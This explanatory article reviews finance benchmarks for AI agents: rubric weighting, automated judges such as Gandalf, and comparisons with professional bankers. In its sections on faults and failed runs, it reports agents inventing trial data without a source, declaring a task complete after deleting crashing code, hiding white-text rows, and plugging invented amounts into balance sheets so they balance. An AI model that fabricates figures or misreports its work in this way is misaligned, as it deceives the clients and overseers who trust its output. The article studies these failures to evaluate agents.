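Each criterion also has a weight of 1 (nice to have), 3 (minor), 5 (major) or 10 (critical). Technical correctness was meant to count the most.

### Calculating a score

The weights enter the score as follows:

score = 100 × (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

The first three criteria below come from the merger task, with the verdicts on GPT-5.4's workbook. The last two are invented.

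| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The balance sheet balances | 10 | no |
| The funding equals the cost of the deal, about $122.6 billion | 10 | yes |
| All calculated values are formulas | 10 | no |
| The table of results has five rows and five columns | 5 | yes |
| Amounts have one decimal place | 1 | yes |

The agent gets 16 of 36 points, or 44.4%. Without weights it would get 60%, because the invented criteria, which are easy, would count as much as the balance sheet.

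In a full rubric, a single critical criterion makes up a small part of the score. The merger task, for example, has 167 criteria. If their average weight were 5, a balance sheet that didn't balance would lower the agent's score by only 1.2 points out of 100. A file can therefore score above 95% and still contain an error that no bank would let a client see, so *BankerToolBench* also counts the deliverables that meet every critical criterion.

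Yes-or-no grading also doesn't show how serious a fault is. The merger workbook lost 10 points on the formula criterion, and the only evidence against it was one cell with a typed value instead of a formula. An agent using Claude Opus 4.6 lost the same 10 points for a valuation of Uber that contained no formulas.

The Uber task has a more serious problem. One critical criterion requires a value for the whole business within 5% of $84.5 billion, and the agent calculated $174.7 billion. The request specifies the discount rate and how to calculate the terminal value, but not a growth rate. The banker assumed that revenue would grow by 7% a year, although it had grown by 18% in 2024. The agent's figures imply growth of about 12.5% in 2025, as well as a much larger increase in profit margins. Unless one of the input files specified these assumptions, the rubric penalises even a defensible forecast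 if it differs from the banker's. A better criterion might check that the value follows from the stated assumptions and that those assumptions are reasonable, though reasonableness would be harder to grade.

### Rubrics derived from existing files

Bankers spent hundreds of hours on these rubrics. In *FinProBench*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba propose a less labor-intensive method that derives the criteria from work professionals have already published. They collected 1,723 documents from 57 financial occupations, with at least 20 per occupation.

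A language model lists the features of each document, such as its structure, its terminology and the depth of its analysis. The method keeps the features that appear in at least 60% of an occupation's documents and turns them into weighted criteria. Automated checks then test whether the criteria are clear and whether they separate good files from worse ones. The method can uncover standards that people follow without stating them. For example, stockbrokers' research reports always include a section on risks, even if nobody asks for one.

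A new task can reuse 60% to 70% of the rubric criteria because they apply to every task in the same occupation. Wang and colleagues estimate that this cuts the work from about four hours to 35 minutes. The finished rubrics have 38 to 49 criteria and, unlike BankerToolBench's, include some that subtract points for catastrophic mistakes.

The real documents helped most in specialised occupations. For 30 occupations with familiar kinds of document, rubrics that a model wrote from the request alone scored 89.2% in the team's evaluation, almost as high as the 90.7% for rubrics that used the real documents. For 27 occupations that were more specialised, the scores were 78.0% without the documents and 99.1% with them.

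However, a feature can be common without being important, and a published report seldom includes the spreadsheet behind it. When language models graded files with these rubrics, the professionals' work averaged 73.7% and the work of three AI systems averaged between 69.6% and 70.3%, a difference within the margin of error. The AI systems may have been nearly as good as the professionals, or the rubrics may mostly reward conventions that language models imitate well. A banker testing a merger model needs criteria about that particular deal.

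### Results in April 2026 and since

Handshake AI tested nine models in the same harness. Gandalf, an agentic judge that agreed with bankers on 88.2% of criteria, graded the files. The average scores below come from The Decoder's article *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready*, which reproduces the study's charts. The pass rate is the share of deliverables that scored at least 80%.

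| Model | Average score | Pass rate | All critical criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 58.1% | 16% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.6% | 10% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.2% | 9% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.4% | 0% | 0% |

The best agent missed more than 40% of the available points. It met every critical criterion on about 2% of tasks, and its pass rate falls to 13% if all three of its runs on a task must pass.

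Scores varied widely by type of work. Across all nine AI models, lists of possible buyers for a company averaged 57.5%, while merger models averaged 35.2%. Each type had only five or six tasks, but the difference is plausible because a list with one unsuitable buyer is still useful, whereas one wrong link in a merger model can change every result after it.

An earlier version of the study, *Evaluating Frontier Agents on End-to-End Investment Banking Workflows*, involved 175 bankers and tasks of up to eight hours. Claude Opus 4.5 came first among eight models, with a success rate of 33.8%. In April it came fifth with a score of 52.3%, but that score and the earlier success rate measure different things.

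Much stronger models have appeared since April, but results for them on this benchmark are scarce. The *BankerToolBench* page of LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists only MiniMax M3, whose 76.1% is 18 points above GPT-5.4's score. But MiniMax ran the test itself in a different harness and used one of its own models as the judge. A more lenient judge could explain part of the difference. Handshake AI has also revised the benchmark, and Dücker and colleagues use version 1.1.

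*DeepFinance* (Hahn et al., 2026), a newer benchmark, gives a better idea of what current agents can do. It has 21 tasks from investment banking and private equity, where firms buy and sell whole companies. The tasks take a professional 27.1 hours on average and have about 84 criteria each. GPT-6 Astra did best in November, meeting 57.6% of the criteria, although the top four entries were too close to separate. GPT-5.4 had almost the same score on BankerToolBench in April, but the *DeepFinance* tasks are more than five times as long. Hahn and colleagues found that leading models often calculated correctly from the wrong inputs, or found evidence that should have changed a decision and then didn't act on it.

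### What counts as acceptable

The 80% threshold comes from a separate study in which 21 bankers rated files by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 without using the rubrics. They were asked how close each file was to something they would send to their boss. The Decoder gives the distribution of the 172 ratings:

| Rating | Share |
|---|---|
| Sendable as it is | 0% |
| Needs light edits | 13% |
| Needs moderate edits | 19% |
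| Needs major rework | 41% |
| Unusable | 27% |

Handshake AI counted the top two ratings as acceptable. It then looked for the score that best separated acceptable files from the rest, using this ratio:

relative risk = (share acceptable at or above the threshold) / (share acceptable below it)

The ratio peaked at 3.35 with a threshold of 80%. A file that scored at least 80% was more than three times as likely to be acceptable as one that scored less.

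Even so, fewer than half of the ratings for files above the threshold must have been acceptable. If half had been, the share below the threshold would have been about 15% (50% / 3.35), and the overall share would have been higher than that. But only 13% of all the ratings were acceptable. GPT-5.4's pass rate of 16% therefore probably overstates how many of its files a banker would send after light edits.

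The threshold also rests on only about 22 cases (13% of 172 ratings). Handshake AI chose it because it worked best on these same ratings, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. But bankers are not much better at predicting each other's ratings. A second banker was 3.68 times as likely to find a file acceptable if the first had accepted it as if the first had rejected it.

An agent's file can save a banker time even when it is far from acceptable. In 69% of the ratings, the banker would have worked from the agent's file instead of starting again. But in 55%, the banker thought submitting the file unchanged had an over 99% chance of a bad outcome. *BankerToolBench* gives no ratings on this scale for files made by bankers, so it is unclear how often a junior colleague's first draft would be rated good enough to send.

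### Faults behind a polished surface

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 63% for client readiness, the highest of any model, but only 47% for technical correctness. Its workbooks looked professional, but most of the key values were hardcoded. Opus 4.5 had the same fault.

GPT-5.4 sometimes did this too. In one task, it had to show how buying the software company PagerDuty would affect Datadog's earnings per share if Datadog paid in cash, stock or both. The agent calculated everything in a Python script and pasted the results into Excel, although the script contained an unused function for writing formulas. The file scored 22%.

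People easily overlook this fault. In a blind test, bankers compared files that GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 had produced for the same tasks. Excluding ties, they judged the file with the higher rubric score more accurate in 82.6% of cases. When Handshake AI questioned the bankers afterwards, many admitted they had forgotten to check whether the key values came from formulas. Experts who compare files in GDPval could miss the same thing, while every grader using a rubric has to check for it.

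Some mistakes came from a poor understanding of finance. In another merger model, GPT-5.4 added $75 million of cost synergies to revenue instead of subtracting them from costs. Profit before tax is the same either way, so a check of earnings per share would not reveal the error. But revenue is too high, so any profit margin calculated from it is wrong.

Files also contradicted themselves. In one deck, a slide gave a company's revenue for the last twelve months as $189.5 billion, and the next slide gave it as $201.0 billion, labeled 2025. The two numbers may cover different periods, but a client would still have to ask which one to use.

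Invented data is harder to spot. One agent had to compare several drugs and cite a source for each trial result. It noted that it needed a better source for one drug, eblasakimab, searched for the developer's filings and found none. It put precise trial results for the drug into the presentation anyway. Nothing on the slide would make a reader suspicious, and a banker in a hurry might not look up one figure for a little-known drug.

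### Where the runs went wrong

To find the causes, a language model read the trajectories of GPT-5.4's failed runs and picked out the earliest step that was clearly wrong. People helped to group these mistakes into four types:

| Type of failure | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code and formulas | 41% | deleting a faulty line of code instead of repairing it |
| Reasoning | 27% | valuing a loss-making company at a multiple of its earnings |
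| Finding data | 18% | repeating a failed request and then giving up |
| Invented data | 13% | typing in an offer price that has no source |

In a typical coding failure, the agent wrote a 550-line script to make a single slide about the company Zoom. The script crashed because it used a nonexistent command for cell borders. The agent deleted the line and declared the task complete. The slide scored 11%, so it must have had faults besides the missing borders.

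In a task about corporate bonds, four of the agent's five requests for filings failed. The error message recommended a tool that lists the available documents, which the agent had already used successfully. Instead, the agent repeated the same four requests and then finished the job with one of the five documents.

Each run counts only under its earliest mistake, so the 13% for invented data probably understates how many files contain it. A run in which an agent gives up looking for a filing and then makes up the number would count as a failure to find data.

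### Adding context to the request

A banker with a year's experience knows things that a request leaves out, such as which costs to exclude or how a table should look. Handshake AI suspected that agents failed partly because they lacked this knowledge. To test this, it had the task writers add two kinds of context to their requests. One explained relevant definitions, conventions and ways of reasoning, and the other described the expected layout and labels.

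Both kinds improved the agents' scores significantly, which suggests that missing knowledge was part of the problem and that bankers can get better work from an agent by writing longer instructions. But the people who wrote the context had also worked on the tasks and rubrics, so a note on how to label a table, for example, may have told the agent what a criterion would check. The gain in usefulness to a banker could therefore be smaller than the gain in score. Writing the instructions also takes time, which reduces the time saved.

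### Training on the rubric

A rubric score can also serve as a reward in training. Handshake AI tried this with two small open models, Qwen 3 4B and Qwen 3 32B, using 80 tasks for training and the other 20 for testing. Each model attempted every task 16 times. More than half of the attempts scored zero, which made training difficult because a model learns nothing from a set of attempts that all score zero.

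The researchers compared two training methods. Dr. GRPO makes a model more likely to repeat what it did in attempts that scored above average for their task. DPO pairs the best attempt at a task with the worst and trains the model to prefer the better one. These are the average scores on the 20 test tasks:

| Model | Before training | After Dr. GRPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 1% | 13% | 11% |
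| Qwen 3 32B | 3% | 12% | 14% |

*BankerToolBench* describes the largest gain as a 13-fold improvement, but the trained models scored less than half as much as Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest of the nine models in the main test. An agent that delivers no file scores zero, so the trained models may have improved partly by delivering a file more often. They did use their tools more, and the researchers found no sign that the models had learned to trick the judge.

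The experiment shows that a weak model can learn from a detailed rubric and do better on new tasks of the same kind. It doesn't show whether the method would help a strong model, whose remaining faults are harder to find. The result also means a developer could raise its model's score by training on the public tasks. Handshake AI asks developers not to do this, and has kept a set of similar tasks private to detect models that do well only on the public ones.

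## BankerVerifierBench: how accurately automated judges grade files

Gandalf, an agentic judge, produces every BankerToolBench score, so the scores are only as reliable as its verdicts on the files. In November 2026, Handshake AI, which built both BankerToolBench and Gandalf, published BankerVerifierBench, a test of Gandalf and three other judges. It consists of 2,464 rubric criteria on which investment bankers have also given verdicts.

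### Why grading a file takes an agent

One BankerToolBench criterion requires earnings per share of about $2.70, $3.74 and $4.74 in the three years after a merger, calculated as combined profit divided by the combined number of shares. To check it, a judge has to find the right sheet, compare the three values and read the formulas behind them. Text extraction can lose those formulas.

Page images also hide formulas and the links between sheets, and can cut off wide sheets, as Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026) point out in *MKA*, a Google DeepMind benchmark of professional tasks with drawings, charts and maps. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate ordinary software, a model that judged from screenshots and the agent's recorded steps agreed with people on 95 of 120 tasks. A program that read the application's internal state agreed with them on 113.

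Dücker and colleagues compared four designs:

- AutoRubric reads the trajectory and never opens the deliverable.
- Archipelago, the grader from APEX-Agents, lists the files that the agent changed, extracts their text and grades from that.
- Agent-as-a-Judge inspects the files, but follows a routine that its designers fixed in advance.
- Gandalf decides for each criterion which files to open and what code to run.

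AutoRubric, from *Autorubric* (2026), reads the agent's trajectory, which includes the scripts the agent used to build the workbook. It can often see the formulas the agent wrote, but it can't see how the finished sheet looks.

The 2024 paper *Agent-as-a-Judge* introduced the fixed routine to grade agents that write AI software. On the paper's 55 tasks, the routine agreed with people about 90% of the time, compared with 60% to 70% for a plain model judge, according to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). But *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared five agentic judges on three general benchmarks and found uneven gains.

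Gandalf runs in the same software environment as the agent it grades, so it can open a workbook in its original format and recalculate it. It works on a temporary copy and can't alter the agent's files. It receives the request, the criteria without their weights, and a page of guidance on banking conventions.

### The test and its measure

Dücker and colleagues drew 24 of BankerToolBench's 100 tasks at random and used one agent's deliverable for each. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 12 and GLM-5 produced the other 12. Two bankers and a senior reviewer supplied the human verdicts, and agreement between the two bankers had a kappa of 0.82.

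A judge could be right on 66.3% of the criteria just by always answering "met", so Dücker and colleagues measure how well a judge identifies the unmet criteria:

- precision = the share of the judge's "unmet" verdicts that are right
- recall = the share of unmet criteria that the judge finds
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Using Gemini 3 Flash, Gandalf marked about 828 criteria as unmet and was right about 716 of them, a precision of 86.6%. The bankers had found 831 unmet criteria, so recall was 86.2% and F1 was 0.864. A judge that always answers "unmet" would get an F1 of 0.504, and one that always answers "met" would get zero.

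Raw agreement can be even more misleading when faults are rare. In *BIABench* (2026), a benchmark of image analysis in biology, a judge agreed with an expert on 97% of critical criteria. But only 8 of the 221 criteria were unmet, and the judge caught 4 of them.

### Accuracy and cost

With Gemini 3 Flash as the model in every design, the results were:

| Judge | Wrong verdicts | Cost of grading all 24 tasks |
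|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | 9.2% | $9.81 |
| Archipelago | 10.3% | $46.73 |
| AutoRubric | 11.1% | $80.92 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 18.5% | $53.25 |

Gandalf is the cheapest because it grades about half a rubric in one session and retains what it has read. Archipelago and AutoRubric make a separate request for every criterion and resend the extracted text or the whole trajectory each time. Producing the agents' work cost $14.36, and grading it with AutoRubric cost more than five times as much. With the more expensive GPT-5.4, AutoRubric cost $189 on a single task, and the researchers stopped the run.

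Archipelago's F1 was 0.852, too close to Gandalf's to establish a difference in accuracy. *BankerToolBench* had called extraction, the method Archipelago uses, "fundamentally incapable" of verifying criteria about formulas, but most criteria evidently don't depend on formulas. A judge can usually confirm from text that a figure matches the request or that a required section exists.

On BankerVerifierBench, Archipelago was right on 89.7% of criteria, whereas in APEX-Agents it agreed with experts on 98.5%, also with Gemini 3 Flash. Most of the drop is probably because the outputs are harder to grade, since most APEX-Agents tasks end in a short message and every BankerToolBench task ends in files.

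Extraction did badly on a second test, a private set of 24 personal-assistant tasks such as managing a calendar and contacting people. Archipelago gave the wrong verdict on 21.8% of the grading criteria, AutoRubric on 7.6% and Gandalf on 5.3%. Archipelago marked as unmet half of the criteria that the agents had met, probably because a sent message or a new booking often isn't recorded in a file. AutoRubric can read those actions in the trajectory, and it cost less than a fifth as much as Gandalf.

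### Which checks go wrong

Dücker and colleagues sorted the banking criteria into nine types of check. These are the error rates for six of them:

| Type of check | Criteria | Gandalf | Archipelago | Agent-as-a-Judge | AutoRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A figure matches its source | 399 | 4.8% | 5.3% | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| Required parts are present | 322 | 4.9% | 7.0% | 13.6% | 7.0% |
| A calculated figure is right | 522 | 7.0% | 9.0% | 19.3% | 11.8% |
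| Accounting logic | 113 | 10.9% | 13.0% | 23.9% | 16.2% |
| Links across sheets and files | 227 | 15.4% | 14.5% | 28.8% | 14.1% |
| Visual style | 406 | 16.1% | 16.2% | 25.0% | 17.0% |

Visual style and links across files make up about a quarter of all the criteria but account for 44% of Gandalf's errors. Opening the files is evidently not enough to grade either accurately. To check a link, a judge has to find the same value in two places and establish that one depends on the other. AutoRubric did this slightly better than Gandalf without opening the files. Its advantage may come from the agent's script, which can show that both values come from one calculation.

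These weaknesses matter to anyone who relies on the scores. Automated judges are least accurate at grading faults such as slides that contradict each other on a company's revenue.

### Guidance and data tools

Dücker and colleagues expected two additions to help Gandalf. One was the page of banking conventions. The other was access to the market-data and filing tools that the agent had used, so that Gandalf could look up figures for itself. They tested every combination:

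| Data tools | Guidance | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.877 |
| yes | no | 0.881 |
| no | yes | 0.873 |
| no | no | 0.877 |

The differences are within the margin of error. The guidance did make Gandalf stricter, so it found more real faults but also raised more false alarms. The data tools were probably redundant, because the agent had already saved most of the downloaded data in its folder and many criteria state the expected value.

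Gandalf could open the files in all four versions, so this experiment doesn't test whether access to them matters. The comparison with the other judges also doesn't isolate the benefit of letting an agent choose its checks, because their designs differ from Gandalf's in several ways.

A comparison with RewardKit provides better evidence for the general approach. RewardKit is a judge from Harbor, the software framework that runs BankerToolBench, and it also lets an agent inspect the original files as it chooses. When both judges used the same OpenAI models, Gandalf scored slightly higher with GPT-5.4 (0.892 to 0.880), and the other three pairs were level. RewardKit cost 24% to 44% less. The two judges were built separately but reached about the same accuracy, and RewardKit did so without the guidance and data tools.

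Gandalf's makers ran all these comparisons, and they gave the banking guidance to Gandalf but not to the three older judges. This probably made little difference, because the guidance helped so little. The banking data and code are public, so other researchers can check those results, but the personal-assistant tasks are not public.

A more serious limitation is that the judges graded work by older agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro came last among the nine models in BankerToolBench's April results, and newer agents may leave faults that are harder to see. In the Remote Labor Index, an automated client calibrated on earlier agents accepted far more of the newer agents' projects than people did.

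### The judge's model and the size of its task

Changing the model inside a judge can change the scores a great deal even if F1 barely moves. The bankers marked 66.3% of the criteria as met, and the judges marked these shares:

| Judge and model | F1 | False alarms | Missed violations | Marked as met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.864 | 111 | 115 | 66.4% |
| Gandalf, GPT-5.4 | 0.892 | 156 | 37 | 61.5% |
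| Gandalf, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.849 | 266 | 22 | 56.4% |
| Archipelago, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.852 | 156 | 98 | 63.9% |
| Archipelago, GPT-5.4 | 0.765 | 394 | 71 | 53.2% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.702 | 159 | 296 | 71.8% |

Gandalf's F1 is about the same with Gemini 3 Flash as with GPT-6.1 Sol. But if every criterion had equal weight, the same deliverables would score 66% with Gemini and 56% with GPT-6.1 Sol. Gemini's wrong passes and wrong fails almost exactly cancel out, while GPT-6.1 Sol misses very few faults but rejects a lot of work that the bankers accepted.

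Some of those rejections may be correct. In Finch, the judge flagged typed-in numbers that human graders had missed, and *MBABench-2.0* reports that stronger judge models flagged more violations. Bankers would have to recheck the disputed criteria to determine how many of GPT-6.1 Sol's apparent false alarms are real faults.

A missed violation gives credit for bad work, and an agent trained with the judge may learn to repeat the fault. A false alarm withholds credit from good work, which can slow training but doesn't reward a mistake.

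GPT-5.4 affected Archipelago much more than Gandalf. Archipelago's false alarms rose from 156 to 394, almost a quarter of the criteria that were met. This is probably because GPT-5.4 rejects a criterion when the extracted text lacks the evidence, whereas in Gandalf it can look for the evidence itself. So the near tie between extraction and Gandalf holds for one model and may not hold for others.

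A judge's price is a poor guide to its accuracy. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest F1, at 0.895, but cost $48.62 for the 24 tasks. GPT-5.4 Mini reached 0.883 for $14.00, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reached only 0.866 for $45.17.

Accuracy also depends on the number of criteria per session. With Gemini 3 Flash, reducing the batch from 64 criteria to 16 raised F1 from 0.858 to 0.880. Smaller batches brought no further gain. With four criteria per session, F1 was 0.870 and the cost was nearly three times as high as with 16, because Gandalf had to reopen the same files in every session.

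### When the bankers disagree

*BankerToolBench* reports an earlier check of Gandalf on 13 tasks with 1,356 criteria. Two bankers graded the files, and a third settled the final verdicts:

| Comparison | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| First banker and second banker | 84.6% | 0.69 |
| First banker and final verdicts | 90.9% | 0.82 |
| Second banker and final verdicts | 85.8% | 0.72 |
| Gandalf and final verdicts | 88.2% | 0.76 |

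*BankerToolBench* compares Gandalf's 88.2% agreement with the final verdicts to the bankers' 84.6% agreement with each other, and concludes that Gandalf is about as reliable as a trained human grader. Because these figures measure different things, it is fairer to compare Gandalf with each banker's agreement with the final verdicts. On that measure, Gandalf falls between the bankers.

The final verdicts are not certain either. The two bankers differed from them on 9.1% and 14.2% of criteria, which adds up to 23.3%, but disagreed with each other on only 15.4%. The other 7.9 points must come from criteria on which both differed from the final verdict, each counted twice in the sum. The third banker therefore overruled a shared verdict on about 4% of criteria. If two bankers can make the same mistake, the third presumably makes some too, so a judge that matches 88% of the final verdicts could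 be better or worse than 88% accurate.

An average can also hide a serious weakness. Gandalf marked 39.6% of the unmet criteria about following instructions as met, compared with 13.2% of those about technical correctness. An agent would therefore often have received credit for instructions it ignored.

*MKA* has much clearer criteria, each of which states the expected value, tolerance or property. Three experts graded one deliverable for each of 50 tasks and agreed with each other 99.8% of the time. The benchmark's agentic judge, which uses GPT-6 Luna, agreed with them 96.2% of the time. It wrongly marked 2.1% of the met criteria as violated and missed 7.1% of the violations. It sometimes missed a violation because the right value appeared somewhere in the deliverable, even though the agent had settled on a different answer.

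That judge is more accurate than Gandalf by this measure but clearly less reliable than the experts. That gap would be hard to detect if the experts disagreed as often as the bankers did. The study covered only the more important criteria, and Singh and colleagues caution that the result may not apply to minor formatting checks. Criteria with a stated answer also leave out some questions bankers care about, such as whether a forecast is reasonable.

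### The same slides under different judges

Developers also use judges to check whether their systems are improving. *Better Deck or Different Judge?* (Gibert, Despujols and Rochet, 2026) tests how far developers can trust those judgments. The paper's system writes presentations for bankers by combining a small language model, Qwen3.8-27B, with financial calculations, templates and automatic checks.

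The system repeatedly regenerated a set of 17 presentations over eight rounds of development. In most rounds, Claude Opus graded them out of 100 and listed their defects, and coding agents then fixed many of the causes. The average score rose from 63.3 in the first round to 75.8 in the seventh.

The researchers had judges grade the same presentations again to measure how much scores vary between passes. The average score Opus gave was 2.0 points higher on the second pass in one round and 1.1 points higher in another. Scores for individual presentations varied more, and a difference of up to about eight points between two passes could be chance.

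Changing the judge had a much larger effect. Claude Sonnet scored the fifth-round presentations 11.8 points higher than Opus did, almost as much as the total gain from seven rounds of work. Sonnet rated five of the 17 presentations as ready to send to a client unchanged, while Opus rated none that highly. A team that switched from Opus to Sonnet at that point could have mistaken the higher scores for a large improvement in the presentations.

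Five days later, Sonnet graded the same files again. Its average was 73.8, which was 13.0 points below its earlier result and 1.2 below Opus's. Gibert and colleagues could not identify the cause. The settings, the tools or the version of the model may have changed, so two scores from a judge with the same name are not necessarily comparable.

The improvement between the first and seventh rounds was probably real, though. Eight judges from six model families graded both sets, and all scored the later one higher, by 5.6 to 13.9 points. The five non-Anthropic judges, which had played no part in development, scored it 7 to 14 points higher.

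The judges disagreed much more about how good the final presentations were. The average score was 75.5 with Sonnet as the judge and 93.4 with Qwen. Three lenient judges would have sent 9 or 10 of the 17 presentations unchanged, while Opus, Sonnet and GPT-6 Luna Pro would have sent none. The choice of judge accounted for 59% of the variation in the final scores, and differences between the presentations accounted for only 14%. In the first round, when the presentations varied more in quality, the choice of judge accounted for 23% and differences between the presentations for 59%.

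The rubric probably explains part of this. It has eight broad criteria worth 5 to 20 points each, such as financial depth and the quality of the recommendation, so a judge has to decide how many points a decent analysis deserves. The yes-or-no criteria in BankerVerifierBench leave less room for judgment, but changing Gandalf's model still changed the share of criteria marked as met by ten percentage points.

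No bankers graded the presentations, so the agreement among judges can't show that the later ones were more useful. Gibert and colleagues recommend that developers compare systems with one judge in one configuration, repeat the grading, and have experts check a sample. After the fourth round of their own project, Opus's average never changed by more than two points between consecutive graded rounds. Regrading unchanged slides had produced shifts of that size, so the scores can't show whether the later work improved the presentations.

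## FrontierFinance: professionals do the same tasks

An agent's low score may reflect a harsh rubric as much as weak work, so readers need human scores to compare it with. In *FrontierFinance*, Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues (2026) had professionals do ten of the benchmark's 25 tasks and compared their scores with those of two agents.

MIT, the financial data company S&P Global and its AI subsidiary Kensho released the benchmark in April 2026. An unrelated benchmark from the same year, also called *FrontierFinance*, comes from Samaya Research and grades written answers to investment-research questions.

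### The tasks and the rubric

Agents build three-statement, discounted cash flow, merger, leveraged buyout and lender models from scratch, with five tasks for each kind. A lender model tests whether a borrower can repay its debts.

A former investment banker and an AI data expert developed the tasks, and other finance professionals reviewed them. The agents have to find the companies' accounts themselves.

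In one task, a private equity firm considers buying the games company Electronic Arts for $210 a share, or $54.6 billion. The agent must forecast five years of results, show how quickly the company could repay $18 billion of new debt, and calculate the buyer's annual return. It must also write a slide deck that recommends for or against the deal.

The workbook contains a loop because interest depends on the remaining debt, the debt depends on how much cash is available to repay it, and the cash depends on the interest. Excel can recalculate such a loop until the numbers settle, but an error in the loop can persist through each recalculation. The task therefore requires a switch that sets interest to zero and breaks the loop.

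A working switch earns 20 points, one that the formulas ignore earns 10, and a missing switch earns none. BankerToolBench would mark the same criterion only as met or unmet. Krumdick and colleagues set the levels to deduct more points for faults that take a person more work to repair. The buyout rubric totals 940 points, including 180 for the slide deck.

The rubric also requires a score of zero for any file that uses the wrong filings or accounting periods, or that contains only typed numbers and no formulas.

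### How people did and graded the work

Unpaid volunteers attempted the ten tasks, two of each kind. They were finance professionals with two to five years of experience, including two or three years in financial modelling, and had not helped to build the benchmark. They received the same instructions as the agents, including the rubric, and had to work without their usual Excel plug-ins.

Krumdick and colleagues don't report how many people took part. They attribute the short times for lender models to practice gained on buyout models, so some participants evidently did more than one task. The baseline may therefore represent the work of fewer than ten people.

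A finance expert graded the human files, while data annotators graded the agents' files. The annotators had finance degrees but had mostly built templates, not complete financial models. Two or three of them graded each file, and a finance analyst checked their scorecards. FrontierFinance doesn't mention blind grading, and the annotators presumably knew they were grading AI work.

Using different graders for people and agents is a serious weakness. Krumdick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.965 between the annotators' scores and the lead expert's, but a correlation doesn't measure a constant difference in strictness. It would still be perfect if the annotators always gave six points less than the expert, and six points is roughly the gap between the professionals and the better agent.

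### Scores for people and agents

These are the average scores and the professionals' average working time for each kind of financial model:

| Financial model | Professionals | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Professionals' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merger | 75.3% | 75.3% | 74.3% | 18.5 hours |
| Three-statement | 72.5% | 61.5% | 52.1% | 35 hours |
| Leveraged buyout | 73.3% | 69.4% | 55.7% | 20 hours |
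| Lender | 77.9% | 73.7% | 67.0% | 7 hours |
| Discounted cash flow | 86.8% | 74.6% | 59.9% | 11 hours |
| All ten tasks | 77.2% | 70.9% | 61.8% | 18.3 hours |

Chance probably doesn't explain the professionals' lead over Opus 4.6, but it could explain their lead over GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 scored higher than the professional on three of the ten tasks, including the Electronic Arts buyout. Almost half of its total deficit comes from one task, a three-statement model of the software company Rackspace, on which it scored 49.2% and the professional scored 77.4%.

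All 30 files have scores well above zero, even though the study separately marks files that failed the gate, so the averages evidently don't apply the automatic zero. The gap could change if they did.

Krumdick and colleagues conclude that people are more likely than agents to produce client-ready work, but what they count is files that would be quicker to rebuild than to repair: one of the professionals' ten, two of GPT-5.4's and six of Opus 4.6's. A file worth repairing can still be far from ready for a client. The difference between one file and two is also too small to show that the professionals did better than GPT-5.4.

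GPT-5.4 took just under an hour per task, and Opus 4.6 took about 43 minutes. Both agents are several releases old, and newer ones may well have closed a six-point gap.

### Different faults behind similar scores

The agents were good at finding information in filings and explaining a deal in general terms, but their workbooks were much weaker. The agents linked forecasts to the wrong years, combined unrelated amounts in one formula and often replaced formulas with typed numbers. Neither agent could build a working loop between interest and debt.

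Some faults were hard to spot. One agent needed a table showing how the result changes with two assumptions. Excel has a built-in function for this, but the agent imitated it with about 88 hidden, unlabeled rows in white text. Agents also often made balance sheets balance by inserting implausible, invented amounts, which a balance check would not catch.

The professionals built well-organised workbooks with correctly linked formulas and working switches, but their judgment was weaker. They sometimes assumed that a cost would stay at a fixed percentage of sales, used a short historical average despite a clear trend, or applied the same growth rate every year without explaining why.

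A professional's file and an agent's file with the same score can need very different amounts of work to fix. If the formulas work, a manager can usually correct a simplistic growth rate by changing one cell, but repairing an agent's workbook may require checking every link.

Professionals also lose few points for the kind of mistake they make. In the buyout rubric, the quality of revenue and expense forecasts is worth only 30 of the 940 points, and using management's guidance is worth another 30. Giving forecasting more weight could have changed the gap. Krumdick and colleagues don't publish scores by rubric category, so it is unclear how many points were lost to each weakness.

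### What a human baseline adds

GPT-5.4 lost 29 points out of 100 on these tasks, and the professionals lost 23. Without the human scores, a reader might have attributed all 29 lost points to the agent's weaknesses.

Professionals can score far lower than that. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) tested 12 licensed accountants on four simplified tasks from a benchmark by Mercor, the company behind APEX-Agents. They had to search a company's files, calculate month-end figures and fill in a table. The accountants had an average of about five and a half years of experience and scored about 37%. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts.

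Barton attributes the low human scores partly to how the tasks were made. The task writers had designed them to make AI models fail, so the tasks contained many details that were easy to miss, and overlooking one number could ruin a score. The writers expected a junior accountant to score 30% and a mid-level one 55%.

The accountants also had no colleagues to ask and no previous knowledge of the company. The result is good evidence that AI is better at this kind of detailed search and calculation, but not that it is better at an accountant's whole job.

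People who attempt the tasks can also find faults in the benchmark. When independent experts redid 96 of the APEX-Agents tasks, Vidgen and colleagues found minor problems with the request, rubric or accompanying data in 10% of them.

People and agents can be compared fairly only if they are graded to the same standard. Krumdick and colleagues found that their automated judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, consistently overrated the agents. It gave GPT-5.4 an average of 87.5% across all 25 tasks, ten points above the professionals' 77.2%, while human graders gave GPT-5.4 only 70.9% on the ten tasks they checked. The detailed rubric raised the judge's correlation with human scores from 0.20 to about 0.63, but the judge was still too lenient.

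### Why baselines are costly and fragile

The professionals spent 183 hours on ten files, and the grading took more than 50 hours. At the same pace, having three professionals attempt each of the 25 tasks would take about 1,370 hours, excluding grading.

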